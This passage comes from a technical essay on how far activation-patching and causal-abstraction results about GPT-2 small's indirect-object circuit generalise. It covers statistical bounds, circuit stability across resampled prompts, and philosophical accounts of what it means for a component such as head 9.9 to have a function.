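The formula assumes one estimate and a sample size fixed in advance. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and wants every margin to hold at once can divide δ by 144, which raises the required number of prompts from 738 to 1,732. A researcher who watches the results come in and stops when they look good needs a bound that holds at every sample size, such as the confidence sequences Asiaee supplies. At 2,000 prompts, the Hoeffding margin is 0.030 if the researcher fixed that number beforehand and 0.070 if they could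 have stopped at any time. A confidence sequence that adapts to how much the scores vary gave a margin of about 0.005 on the indirect-object task.

Averages are the wrong way to test a claim about every prompt. One exception refutes such a claim, but finding none in a sample only limits how common exceptions are likely to be. If a share *p* of the population are exceptions, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03, so if 100 prompts contain no exceptions, the upper limit on the exception rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 prompts with no exceptions, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995.

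Asiaee's experiment on the indirect-object circuit restored sets of heads to their clean activations in the contrast run and measured mean recovery on up to 2,000 prompts. The last two columns give the number of prompts needed for the adaptive bound to put the mean above a threshold.

| Heads restored | Estimated mean recovery | Prompts to establish 0.90 | Prompts to establish 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
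| 3 (the name movers) | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The cruder Hoeffding version had not established even 0.90 for the three name movers after all 2,000 prompts.

Because the score can't exceed 1, a mean this high also limits how many prompts can score far below it. If the mean recovery is at least 0.95, the average shortfall from 1 is at most 0.05, so at most a tenth of prompts can recover less than half of the clean behaviour. A mean of 0.375, as for the three invented heads, sets no such limit. The high mean under denoising shows that the three name movers are nearly always enough to restore most of the behaviour. It doesn't show that the behaviour depends on them, and other components make up for most of the loss when a researcher ablates them. Asiaee notes that the bounds cover only the accuracy of the estimate, not whether the score captures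 the right mechanism.

### What templated prompts sample

All these figures hold for the population the prompts came from. For the indirect-object task, that population is the set of sentences the templates can produce. The claim "Head 9.9 moves names to the output" seems to cover much more, such as dialogue, lists of people, and news stories that mention someone three paragraphs earlier.

Generating more sentences doesn't close this gap. A program with 15 templates can generate thousands of combinations of names but only 15 sentence structures. If a head's effect depends on the structure, 100 sentences from those templates are closer to 15 independent observations than to 100. Even if none of 15 independent observations is an exception, exceptions could still make up as much as 18% of cases. The true share could be higher, because that figure assumes the templates were drawn at random from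 all the relevant sentence structures, and researchers choose them instead.

Researchers still have a good reason to use templates. Patching requires a contrast prompt that differs from the clean prompt in one respect and lines up with it token by token, and most sentences in ordinary text have no obvious partner of this kind. Some test sets do vary the words that fill the templates. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 indirect-object sentences for their benchmark and kept a private test set whose names and objects appear nowhere in the public data. A circuit that does well on the private set has generalised to new names and objects, but not necessarily to new kinds of sentence.

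Researchers often restrict a test set to prompts that the model answers correctly. This is appropriate for the probability of necessity, which is conditional on the effect having occurred. But the result then covers only those prompts, and researchers should mention this when they make a claim about how the model handles the task in general.

### Whether a new sample finds the same circuit

A circuit search scores every edge on a sample of prompts and keeps those above a cutoff. An edge whose true average lies near the cutoff may fall above it in one sample and below it in the next. To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues reran a widely used form of attribution patching on 100 bootstrap resamples, each drawn at random, with replacement, from the original prompts. They also ran it on fresh datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number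 of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of ten edges that share eight have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. The table gives the average index for the indirect-object task.

| Model | Bootstrap resamples | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

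Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach 0.8 under bootstrap resampling before researchers call it stable. No model's circuit reaches that here, though GPT-2 small yielded the same circuit every time on a simpler task, subject-verb agreement.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than drawing new ones did, which is odd because a bootstrap resample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the particular edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more stable. But the bootstrap circuits were also far less accurate. For Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, against 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. The two sets of runs therefore probably differed in something else, such as the amount of data. The low bootstrap figures are good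 evidence that a circuit search can be unstable, but weaker evidence of how unstable it usually is.

These results are consistent with Asiaee's narrow margins. Asiaee fixed a set of heads and measured its average effect, which can be estimated precisely from a few hundred prompts. Méloux and colleagues selected the edges anew from each sample, and small errors in many scores can change which edges are chosen even when every average is fairly accurate.

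The circuit also depends on the settings of the search. On the year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the method produced circuits of between 10 and 33 edges. One had an index of only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven, yet each of the two disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. Agreement with the model's output therefore doesn't determine a unique set of edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers six tasks and five models, reports a further trade-off. Circuits made of heads and MLPs share most of their parts across tasks, even unrelated ones, while circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but much less consistent within it.

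Miller and colleagues had documented a similar sensitivity in 2024 for circuits that researchers had already identified. No two of the seven studies they compared had used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had tested by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. Ablating individual edges instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing outputs with those from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ignoring token positions. Under Wang and colleagues' own kind of ablation, scores varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

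Some parts of a circuit recur across methods. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. One of the most frequent was the direct connection from head 9.9 to the logits, which appeared in 84%, although the task is to complete a year, not a name.

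## Claims that a component performs a function

If head 9.9 also plays a part in completing years, "name mover" may be too narrow a description of it. The label still says more than "Head 9.9 has a large average effect", because it combines three claims:

- *A rule*: the head raises the logit of whichever name it attends to.
- *A contribution*: by doing this, the head helps GPT-2 small to complete sentences with the right name.
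- *A range*: the head follows the rule on some class of inputs, which the label doesn't specify.

An average effect doesn't establish which rule a component follows. Suppose one head promotes the right name, raising its logit by 1.5 on every prompt, and another suppresses the repeated name, lowering its logit by 1.5. Both heads change the logit difference by the same amount on every prompt, but they would behave differently in a sentence where no name repeats.

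Cartwright's capacities and Woodward's invariance concern whether an effect persists when circumstances change. A functional label is also a claim about what the effect contributes to, and philosophers disagree about what makes such a claim true.

### Two accounts of function

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Most people would say pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product.

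Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), explains the difference by starting from something that a whole system can do. On his account, doing φ is the function of a part *x* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do ψ, if:

1. *x* can do φ in *s*, and
2. the analysis adequately explains how *s* can do ψ, partly by appealing to the fact that *x* can do φ.

The heart's pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood, but the noise it makes doesn't. On the rival selected-effects account, which Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different forms, a part's function depends on its history. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function.

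Cummins's account fits a trained network easily, but a component has a function only relative to a stated capacity. Head 5.5, for example, is an induction head. When a sequence *A B* occurs and *A* then appears again, it attends to *B* and helps to predict it. In the indirect-object circuit, however, Wang and colleagues found that later heads use its output as a pointer to the place where the repeated name first appeared. The head therefore has one function relative to continuing repeated text and another relative to choosing "Mary". The negative name movers have no function relative to preferring the right name, since they work against it. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model to hedge and so avoid large penalties when it is wrong, which would be a function relative to a different capacity.

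The capacity needs a definition. Wang and colleagues count a success when the model scores the right name above the repeated one. It nearly always does, but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is about 80%. Different sentences or a stricter definition of success could explain the lower accuracy. An analysis of how the model comes to prefer "Mary" to "John" may not explain how it comes to output "Mary".

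Cummins also requires the analysis to be adequate, and this one is incomplete because it assigns functions only to attention heads. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, so the heads can't do the task without those MLPs.

On the selected-effects account, a head's function is the effect that led training to keep it. Training adjusts a single set of weights step by step to reduce prediction error, so there is no population of competing heads, and one might deny that this is selection. A defender can reply that training still preserves whatever reduces the error. But GPT-2 small was trained on web text, not on 15 sentence templates, so the effect that training preserved may be much broader than moving names.

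The two accounts also treat failures and backups differently. If head 9.9 copies the wrong name, "John," on some prompt, a selected-effects theorist can say that it malfunctioned, whereas on Cummins's account it didn't contribute to the right answer on that prompt. On Cummins's account, the backup name movers have a function relative to the model's capacity to answer correctly after damage. On the selected-effects account, whether backing up is their function depends on why training produced them, which is unsettled.

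Experiments on a finished network provide direct evidence about functions in Cummins's sense. Showing that a function is a selected effect would also require evidence from the training process. Wang and colleagues' case for the label "name mover" supports a function in Cummins's sense.

### How the name movers earned their label

The first evidence came from path patching, which replaced heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences containing three unrelated names. This identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the largest direct contributors to the logit difference.

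Wang and colleagues then found that the heads attended mostly to the right name, and hypothesized that the heads copy whatever they attend to. To test this, they compared how much a head attended to a name with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit. Across 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81.

The copying test examines a head outside its normal setting. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first layer, where it still mostly encodes that name, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The name movers nearly always put the original name among the five highest logits. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the matrix for the negative name movers, these heads passed the test on 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. The negative name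 movers read names as the name movers do but push the logits in the opposite direction.

A further experiment separates the rule from the contribution. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences, which let them keep or reverse each signal, or take the name signal from a random name. The table gives the average logit difference.

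| | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name signal from a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both signals are reversed, the name movers attend to "John" and copy it, and the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it preferred the right one before. "Copies the name it attends to" is therefore a better statement of each head's rule than "outputs the right name", which describes the result when the earlier heads work normally.

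Wang and colleagues also ran the model on 100 random tokens, almost none of them names, followed by the same 100 tokens again. Most of the regular, backup and negative name movers wrote along the direction of the next token in the repeated sequence, with the negative ones lowering its logit.

| Evidence | Inputs | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Task sentences and three-name sentences | Contribution |
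| Attention to the right name | Task sentences | Contribution |
| Match between attention and output | Task sentences | Rule |
| Altered signals | Task sentences, with the S-inhibition heads patched | Rule |
| Copying test | Name tokens, largely without their sentences | Rule |
| Repeated random tokens | Random tokens | Range |

Only the last two rows are largely independent of the task sentences, and both are incomplete. The copying test shows what a head would write if it attended to a name, but not when it attends to one. It also used only names, so a head that copies any word would pass. The random-token result suggests that at least some of these heads copy more than names.

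If a "name mover" attention head also moves words that aren't names, saying that it "moves names" is true but misleading, because it suggests that the head would ignore those words. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and someone says that it pecked because the target was crimson. This wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

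Testing the range properly requires other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares indirect object identification with Colored Objects, a task in which the model has to copy a word from a list of options in the prompt. It found that the two tasks largely share their heads. But overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared function, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of heads and MLPs overlap heavily even when the tasks are unrelated.

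### Prompts on which the algorithm has no answer

Wang and colleagues summarise the whole circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They used it to design prompts that should make the model fail, by inserting a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and the gift. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and leaves no name to output.

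| Sentences | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The middle row is a control, which shows that adding a sentence doesn't by itself hurt the model's performance. The last row confirms that repetition matters, as the algorithm implies. But the model still prefers the right name on 76.6% of these prompts, which the algorithm can't explain. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their analysis of the original sentences didn't cover this because those sentences contain only one "Mary".

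*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examined such variants and found that the model reuses all the circuit's components and adds only some new input connections. The circuit can also do the task on prompts where the three-step algorithm should fail. These results support the labels of the individual heads over a wider range than Wang and colleagues had tested, but count against the algorithm as a full description of how the heads work together. Franco and colleagues later found that different signals steer head 9.9 depending on the order of the names, which also suggests that the head's rule carries over better than the account of what controls it.

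### Causal abstraction

The three-step algorithm makes predictions about the inside of the network as well as its output. Causal abstraction is a way of testing them. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network *L* and the algorithm *H* as causal models, and define an alignment between them. For each variable *X* of the algorithm, the alignment specifies:

- a set Π_*X* of variables in the network, such as the outputs of certain heads. The sets don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none.
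- a function π_*X* that translates the values of those network variables into a value of *X*.

Taken together, these functions give a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω from interventions on the network to the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Writing *L*_*i* for the state of the network under intervention *i*, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

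τ(*L*_*i*) = *H*_ω(*i*) for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Choosing an input counts as an intervention here, so the condition also covers every input.

In practice, researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input *b*, but set some variables to the values they have on a source input *s*. For the network, this is activation patching. They do the same to the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests in which the outputs agree. For one algorithm variable *X* and a set *D* of base–source pairs,

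IIA = (1/|*D*|) × Σ 1[ *L*(*b*; Π_*X* ← Π_*X*(*s*)) = *H*(*b*; *X* ← *X*(*s*)) ],

where the sum runs over the pairs (*b*, *s*) in *D*, *L* and *H* now stand for the outputs of the two models, and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

### Two algorithms with the same answers

Consider four sentences that use only Mary and John. Let *T* be the giver's name and *P* the giver's place in the opening clause.

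| Sentence | Opening clause | Giver (*T*) | Giver's place (*P*) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary and John | John | Second | Mary |
| 2 | Mary and John | Mary | First | John |
| 3 | John and Mary | John | First | Mary |
| 4 | John and Mary | Mary | Second | John |

One algorithm stores *T* and outputs the other name, while another stores *P* and outputs the name in the other place. Both answer all four sentences correctly, so no test of ordinary behaviour on these sentences can distinguish them.

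Suppose a network has a component *K* that stores the giver's name, and the rest of the network outputs the other name. If sentence 1 is the base and sentence 3 is the source, *K* is "John" for both, so the patch changes nothing and the network outputs "Mary". The name algorithm also outputs "Mary". In the place algorithm, *P* changes from "second" to "first", so the algorithm rules out "Mary", the first name in sentence 1, and outputs "John".

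The name algorithm agrees with the network on all 16 base–source pairs. The place algorithm agrees only on the 8 pairs whose opening clauses have the same order, for an accuracy of 50%. If the researcher had used only sentences that start with Mary, both algorithms would have scored 100%.

GPT-2 small uses both the position signal and the name signal. In the experiment with altered signals, the average preference followed the position signal whenever the two conflicted. It was −0.99 with only the position reversed and 1.77 with only the name reversed. But the name signal still moved the logit difference by about one in either direction. Interchange accuracy would miss much of that influence if it recorded only which name had the higher logit.

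Algorithms with several internal variables need more tests. Geiger and colleagues use the task of deciding whether two pairs of shapes are alike in being matched or mismatched. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, *Y*₁ for whether the first pair matches and *Y*₂ for whether the second does, and answers "true" if they agree. For example:

- Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Here *Y*₁ is true and *Y*₂ is false, so the answer is "false".
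- Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Here *Y*₁ is false.
- Taking *Y*₁ from the source makes both variables false, so the answer becomes "true".

In a small network built by hand to follow this algorithm, patching the four neurons aligned with *Y*₁ gives the same change. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 81² = 6,561 interchange interventions on each variable and 81³ = 531,441 on both together. The network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them.

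### Many contexts or one

A causal abstraction claim is general because it quantifies over inputs and interventions, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation requires a witness in one fixed context.

An exact abstraction still has consequences for single prompts. Suppose the place algorithm were an exact abstraction of a network, with *P* aligned to some group of heads. On the Mary prompt, changing *P* changes the algorithm's answer from "Mary" to "John". Patching in the group's activation from a prompt where *P* has the other value must therefore change the network's answer too, so the group's activation is a but-for cause of the answer on the Mary prompt. This conclusion applies only to the group as a whole and to patches that the alignment covers.

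An accuracy of 90% doesn't support that inference, because the Mary prompt may be among the other 10% of tests. The opposite inference also fails, because a head can be an actual cause on one prompt without following any rule that could be stated in an algorithm.

The toy backup network shows how redundancy affects the score. Take an algorithm with one variable, "the signal is present", and let the output be whether *Y* is above zero. Aligning the variable with the main component *P* alone makes the algorithm fail on one of the four base–source pairs. When the base has the signal and the source doesn't, the algorithm outputs "no", but the backup *B* keeps the network's *Y* at 2. Aligning the variable with *P* and *B* together raises the accuracy from 75% to 100%. The improvement comes from a better choice of variables, since the network and the algorithm are the same.

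Interchange accuracy is an average, so it is hard to interpret for the same reasons as average patching effects. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one case of a broader measure, for which the researcher chooses how to compare states, what distribution of interventions to use, and how to combine the results. They note that Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed using the largest discrepancy instead. The largest discrepancy suits a claim about every context, while the average suits a claim about typical contexts.

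### When no single algorithm fits

If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading account of what the network does. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this problem by using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs.

One study trained GPT-2 small further until it could add three numbers *X*, *Y* and *Z* from 1 to 10 perfectly, then compared hypotheses about how much of the sum the network had computed at each layer. At an early layer, the network might hold the three numbers separately. Later it might hold *X* + *Y*, with *Z* still to be added, and by the end it would hold the full sum. For each hypothesis, the study searched for a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream that matched the hypothesized quantity.

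Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 only the full sum fitted. In between, each partial hypothesis was only partly accurate. *X* + *Y* did better than *Y* + *Z* or *X* + *Z*, probably because the model processes its input from left to right and has no access to *Z* when it processes *Y*. The full-sum hypothesis was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it is trivial, since it amounts only to the claim that something in the network determines the answer.

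A combined model divides the inputs into groups and assigns an algorithm to each. For example, it might describe the network as adding *X* and *Y* first when *X* is small, and *Y* and *Z* first when *X* is larger. It assigns the trivial algorithm to inputs that no informative algorithm fits. Pîslar and colleagues call the proportion of inputs with an informative algorithm the *strength* of the hypothesis, and the hypothesis's interchange accuracy its *faithfulness*. To divide the inputs, they test every pair under each algorithm. They then build the largest group they can on which one algorithm stays above a chosen accuracy, remove that group, and repeat.

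On the addition task at layer 7, the combined models covered more inputs than single models when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%. The gains were clearer on a second task of evaluating short logical expressions, which has only 64 possible inputs. The table gives results at layer 10.

| Model of the logic task | Inputs covered at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single algorithms | About half or fewer |
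| One combination | 75% |
| Another combination | 88% |

At a required accuracy of 80%, the single and combined models all covered every input, so the advantage depends on the accuracy required.

The method chooses the groups based on which interventions succeeded, so some improvement is expected. Because it could test every possible input in these tasks, the resulting division describes the network even if there is no simple reason for it. Prompts in ordinary language can't all be listed, so for them a combined model supports a general claim only if it comes with a condition that determines which algorithm applies to a new prompt. "The correct name comes second in the opening clause" is such a condition, but a list of prompts on which one algorithm happened to work is not. Eells handled mixed causes similarly, by dividing the population and stating a separate claim for each part.

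### The alignment-map objection

Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually align an algorithm's variable with coordinates of a transformed hidden state rather than with a fixed set of neurons. They apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the hidden state, patch some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the function in reverse. Distributed alignment search, the method Pîslar and colleagues used, restricts the map to a rotation and trains it to maximise agreement with the algorithm.

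Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the hidden states can lead to every possible output.

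This is roughly because, if every input produces a distinct hidden state, the hidden state identifies the input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute any variable the algorithm uses and put it in a separate coordinate. After a patch, the reverse function only has to find a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The network then passes the test even though the map does the computation.

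Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. With non-linear maps, untrained, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange accuracy on indirect object identification. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. On the shape-matching task, non-linear maps scored over 80% on randomly initialised networks, and the differences between layers reported in earlier work disappeared.

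One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem, but the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that some information is encoded in other ways. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build that assumption into the theory. They cite "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks, which linear methods can't separate, and hold that any way of dividing a network into features is a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

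This second reply works only if the map is limited in some way. If any map is allowed and the theorem's assumptions hold, some map will always succeed, so no interchange experiment could refute the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Their results suggest a partial answer. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy. A researcher can therefore fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. If the untrained copy scores as well, the trained network's score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This comparison doesn't settle how complex the map should be, but it can detect maps that supply the algorithm themselves.

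Cummins faced a similar worry, since almost any effect of a part contributes to something the whole can do. He held that the value of an analysis depends on how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain. By that standard, a map that has to compute the algorithm's variables itself explains nothing about the network.

The label "name mover" is much less exposed to the objection. Wang and colleagues directly applied the matrix that the model uses to produce logits to a head's output, rather than training a map to find the names. A claim that some learned direction in the residual stream stores "the repeated name" does depend on a fitted map, so it needs the comparison with an untrained network.

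## What a patching result on one prompt supports at each level

The label "name mover" is based on hundreds of prompts and a reading of the model's weights. Many patching results come from only one component, one clean prompt and one contrast prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that noising head 9.9 on the Mary prompt changes the logit difference from 3 to −1, so that the model now prefers "John". A researcher could make any of six claims about the head from this result.

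In the table, *u*₁ is the Mary prompt and *P* is a prompt population. B(*u*) means that noising the head on prompt *u*, with a stated contrast prompt, stops the model from preferring the right name. A(*u*) means that the head's activation is an actual cause of that preference on *u*. D(*u*) is how much noising the head lowers the logit difference on *u*.

| Claim | Logical form | Further premise | What would refute it |
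|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause here, relative to this contrast | B(*u*₁) | None | A mistake in the experiment |
| Actual cause here | A(*u*₁) | None if B(*u*₁) holds; otherwise a witness | Proof that no witness exists |
| Cause on some prompts | A(*u*) for at least one *u* in *P* | The Mary prompt belongs to *P* | Proof that A(*u*) fails throughout *P* |
| Cause on average | The mean of D(*u*) over *P* is above 0 | The tested prompts are a large enough random sample of *P*, or all of *P* responds alike | A mean of 0 or less in a large random sample |
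| Cause on every prompt of a kind | A(*u*) for every *u* of kind *K* | Prompts of kind *K* respond alike | One prompt of kind *K* on which A(*u*) fails |
| Performs the function | On every input in range *R*, the head follows rule *r*, which helps the network to do ψ | The rule, the range and the contribution to ψ are all right | An input in *R* on which the head departs from *r*, or evidence that *r* doesn't help with ψ |

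The claims are ordered by how far they go beyond the experiment, which isn't always the order of logical strength. A head that raises the logit difference a little on every prompt, like the invented head A, has a positive average effect but need not cause the model's preference on any of them. A head might also be an actual cause on every prompt of a given kind and still have a negative average noising effect, if later components overcompensate for its loss, as they do for head 9.6.

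### Claims that need nothing beyond the run

The but-for claim is about what happened when the researcher ran the network, and running it again would give the same result. The contrast is part of the claim because a different contrast prompt can change the conclusion.

The same levels apply to a denoising result, but it starts from the contrast prompt. Suppose that putting head 9.9's clean activation into the contrast run makes the model prefer "Mary" there. Then the head's original activation on the contrast prompt was a but-for cause of the model's preferring "John" on that prompt. This is a sound claim of actual causation about the contrast prompt, but extending it to the Mary prompt takes a further experiment.

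Every but-for cause is an actual cause, so the invented result also directly supports the actual-cause claim. If the model had still preferred "Mary" after the patch, the researcher would have needed to find a witness.

If head 9.9 is a cause on *u*₁, and *u*₁ is in the population, it follows that the head is a "cause on some prompts", meaning at least one prompt in the population. This conclusion is weak, because the Mary prompt might be the only one, but it refutes the claim that the head never affects which name the model prefers.

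A result on one prompt can also refute a claim about every prompt much more easily than it can establish one. If noising the head on the Mary prompt changes nothing, that refutes the claim that the head is a but-for cause on every prompt of that kind. Refuting the claim that it is an actual cause on every such prompt also requires ruling out every witness on the Mary prompt. The unchanged output gives no grounds for saying that the head has no effect on other prompts.

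### A random sample of prompts

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a framework that helps to show what the later claims need. He considers a population of units, such as people, and two treatments, *t* and *c*. Each unit *u* has two potential responses, *Y*_*t*(*u*) and *Y*_*c*(*u*), and the effect of *t* on that unit, relative to *c*, is

*Y*_*t*(*u*) − *Y*_*c*(*u*).

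In patching, the unit is a prompt, *t* is the ordinary run, *c* is the run with the patch, and *Y* is the logit difference. In the invented result, the effect on the Mary prompt is 3 − (−1) = 4.

Holland points out that nobody can observe both responses of the same unit, and he calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the standard one. One way round the problem is statistical. Researchers give up on the individual effect and estimate the average over the population, using different units for each treatment:

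*T* = E(*Y*_*t*) − E(*Y*_*c*).

Interpretability researchers can measure the individual effect on each prompt, but they still need a sample to estimate the average effect, and one prompt is a very small sample. If a researcher drew the Mary prompt at random from *P* and found the head to be a but-for cause there, they could reasonably conclude that the head is a but-for cause on at least 5% of *P*. If the share were lower, a random draw would turn up such a prompt less than 5% of the time. The researcher could infer hardly anything about the mean of D(*u*), because a single value doesn't show how much the effect varies.

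Even the 5% holds only if the prompt was drawn at random, and it rarely is. Researchers tend to pick a demonstration prompt because the model handles it well and the patch has a clear effect. A prompt chosen that way shows only that the share is above zero.

### Prompts that respond alike

Holland's other way around the Fundamental Problem, which he calls the scientific solution, is to assume that things stay the same. When a light comes on after we flick a switch, we conclude that the switch caused it because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Someone who had just seen the light flicker by itself would hesitate to conclude this. The reasoning assumes that the response to *c* doesn't depend on when we measure it, and that earlier exposure to *c* doesn't affect the later response to *t*. Holland regards such assumptions as untestable.

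Both are true of a network by construction. Its weights don't change between runs, so the order of the runs makes no difference. The single-prompt claims therefore need no further premise.

Generalising to other prompts requires an assumption about how different units, here prompts, respond. Holland's unit homogeneity assumption is that all units respond identically, so that *Y*_*t*(*u*₁) = *Y*_*t*(*u*₂) and *Y*_*c*(*u*₁) = *Y*_*c*(*u*₂). Every result from the Mary prompt would then hold for any other prompt, but the assumption is false because logit differences vary across prompts. A weaker assumption is that the effect is constant, so that *Y*_*t*(*u*) − *Y*_*c*(*u*) is the same for every prompt even if the responses differ.

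A constant effect is enough for the average claim, but not for the claim about every prompt. Take two prompts on which noising the head lowers the logit difference by 4:

| | Clean run | Head noised | But-for cause of the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary prompt | 3 | −1 | Yes |
| Another prompt | 5 | 1 | No |

The effect is the same on both prompts, yet the head is a but-for cause on only one of them. A claim about every prompt of a kind therefore needs its own homogeneity assumption, that the but-for verdict is the same on all of them. Researchers can check this on as many prompts as they like, which Holland's experimenters could not do with their units, but they must still assume it for the prompts they haven't run.

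In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether the assumption holds for whole circuits when prompts look alike. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, including indirect object identification, keeping the task but changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. One variant of the indirect-object task has three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then measured how much of the model's behaviour it reproduced on 200 test prompts from another variant. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it reproduced less of that behaviour than the other variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise would explain.

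| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which object is in which box) | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven indirect-object pairs transferred both ways. The drop in score could be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

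These results are evidence against assuming that a model works the same way on every prompt in a task. They are weaker evidence against a claim about one head, because a circuit can fail on a new variant when it lacks a few connections the variant needs, even though its heads still do what they did before. Even the pairs that failed to transfer in both directions had a median edge overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 of the pairs that transferred both ways.

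A good score on a mixed set of prompts doesn't establish homogeneity either. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the mixed circuit's edges were also in one or both of the separate circuits. The search had merged two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the mixed circuit's score.

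A researcher also can't tell which prompts a model processes alike just by reading them. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found two groups of circuits that depend on the order of the names and hardly at all on the rest of the wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they found many smaller groups that depend on the wording. So a result on the Mary prompt might extend to a rephrased sentence in one model but not in the other. Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits. They treat the resulting groups as hypotheses about what kinds of prompt there are, and further tests can reject these hypotheses.

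### The same weights on every prompt

Patients differ in their bodies, but GPT-2 small applies the same weights to every prompt. This suggests a better argument for generalising than an appeal to resemblance between prompts:

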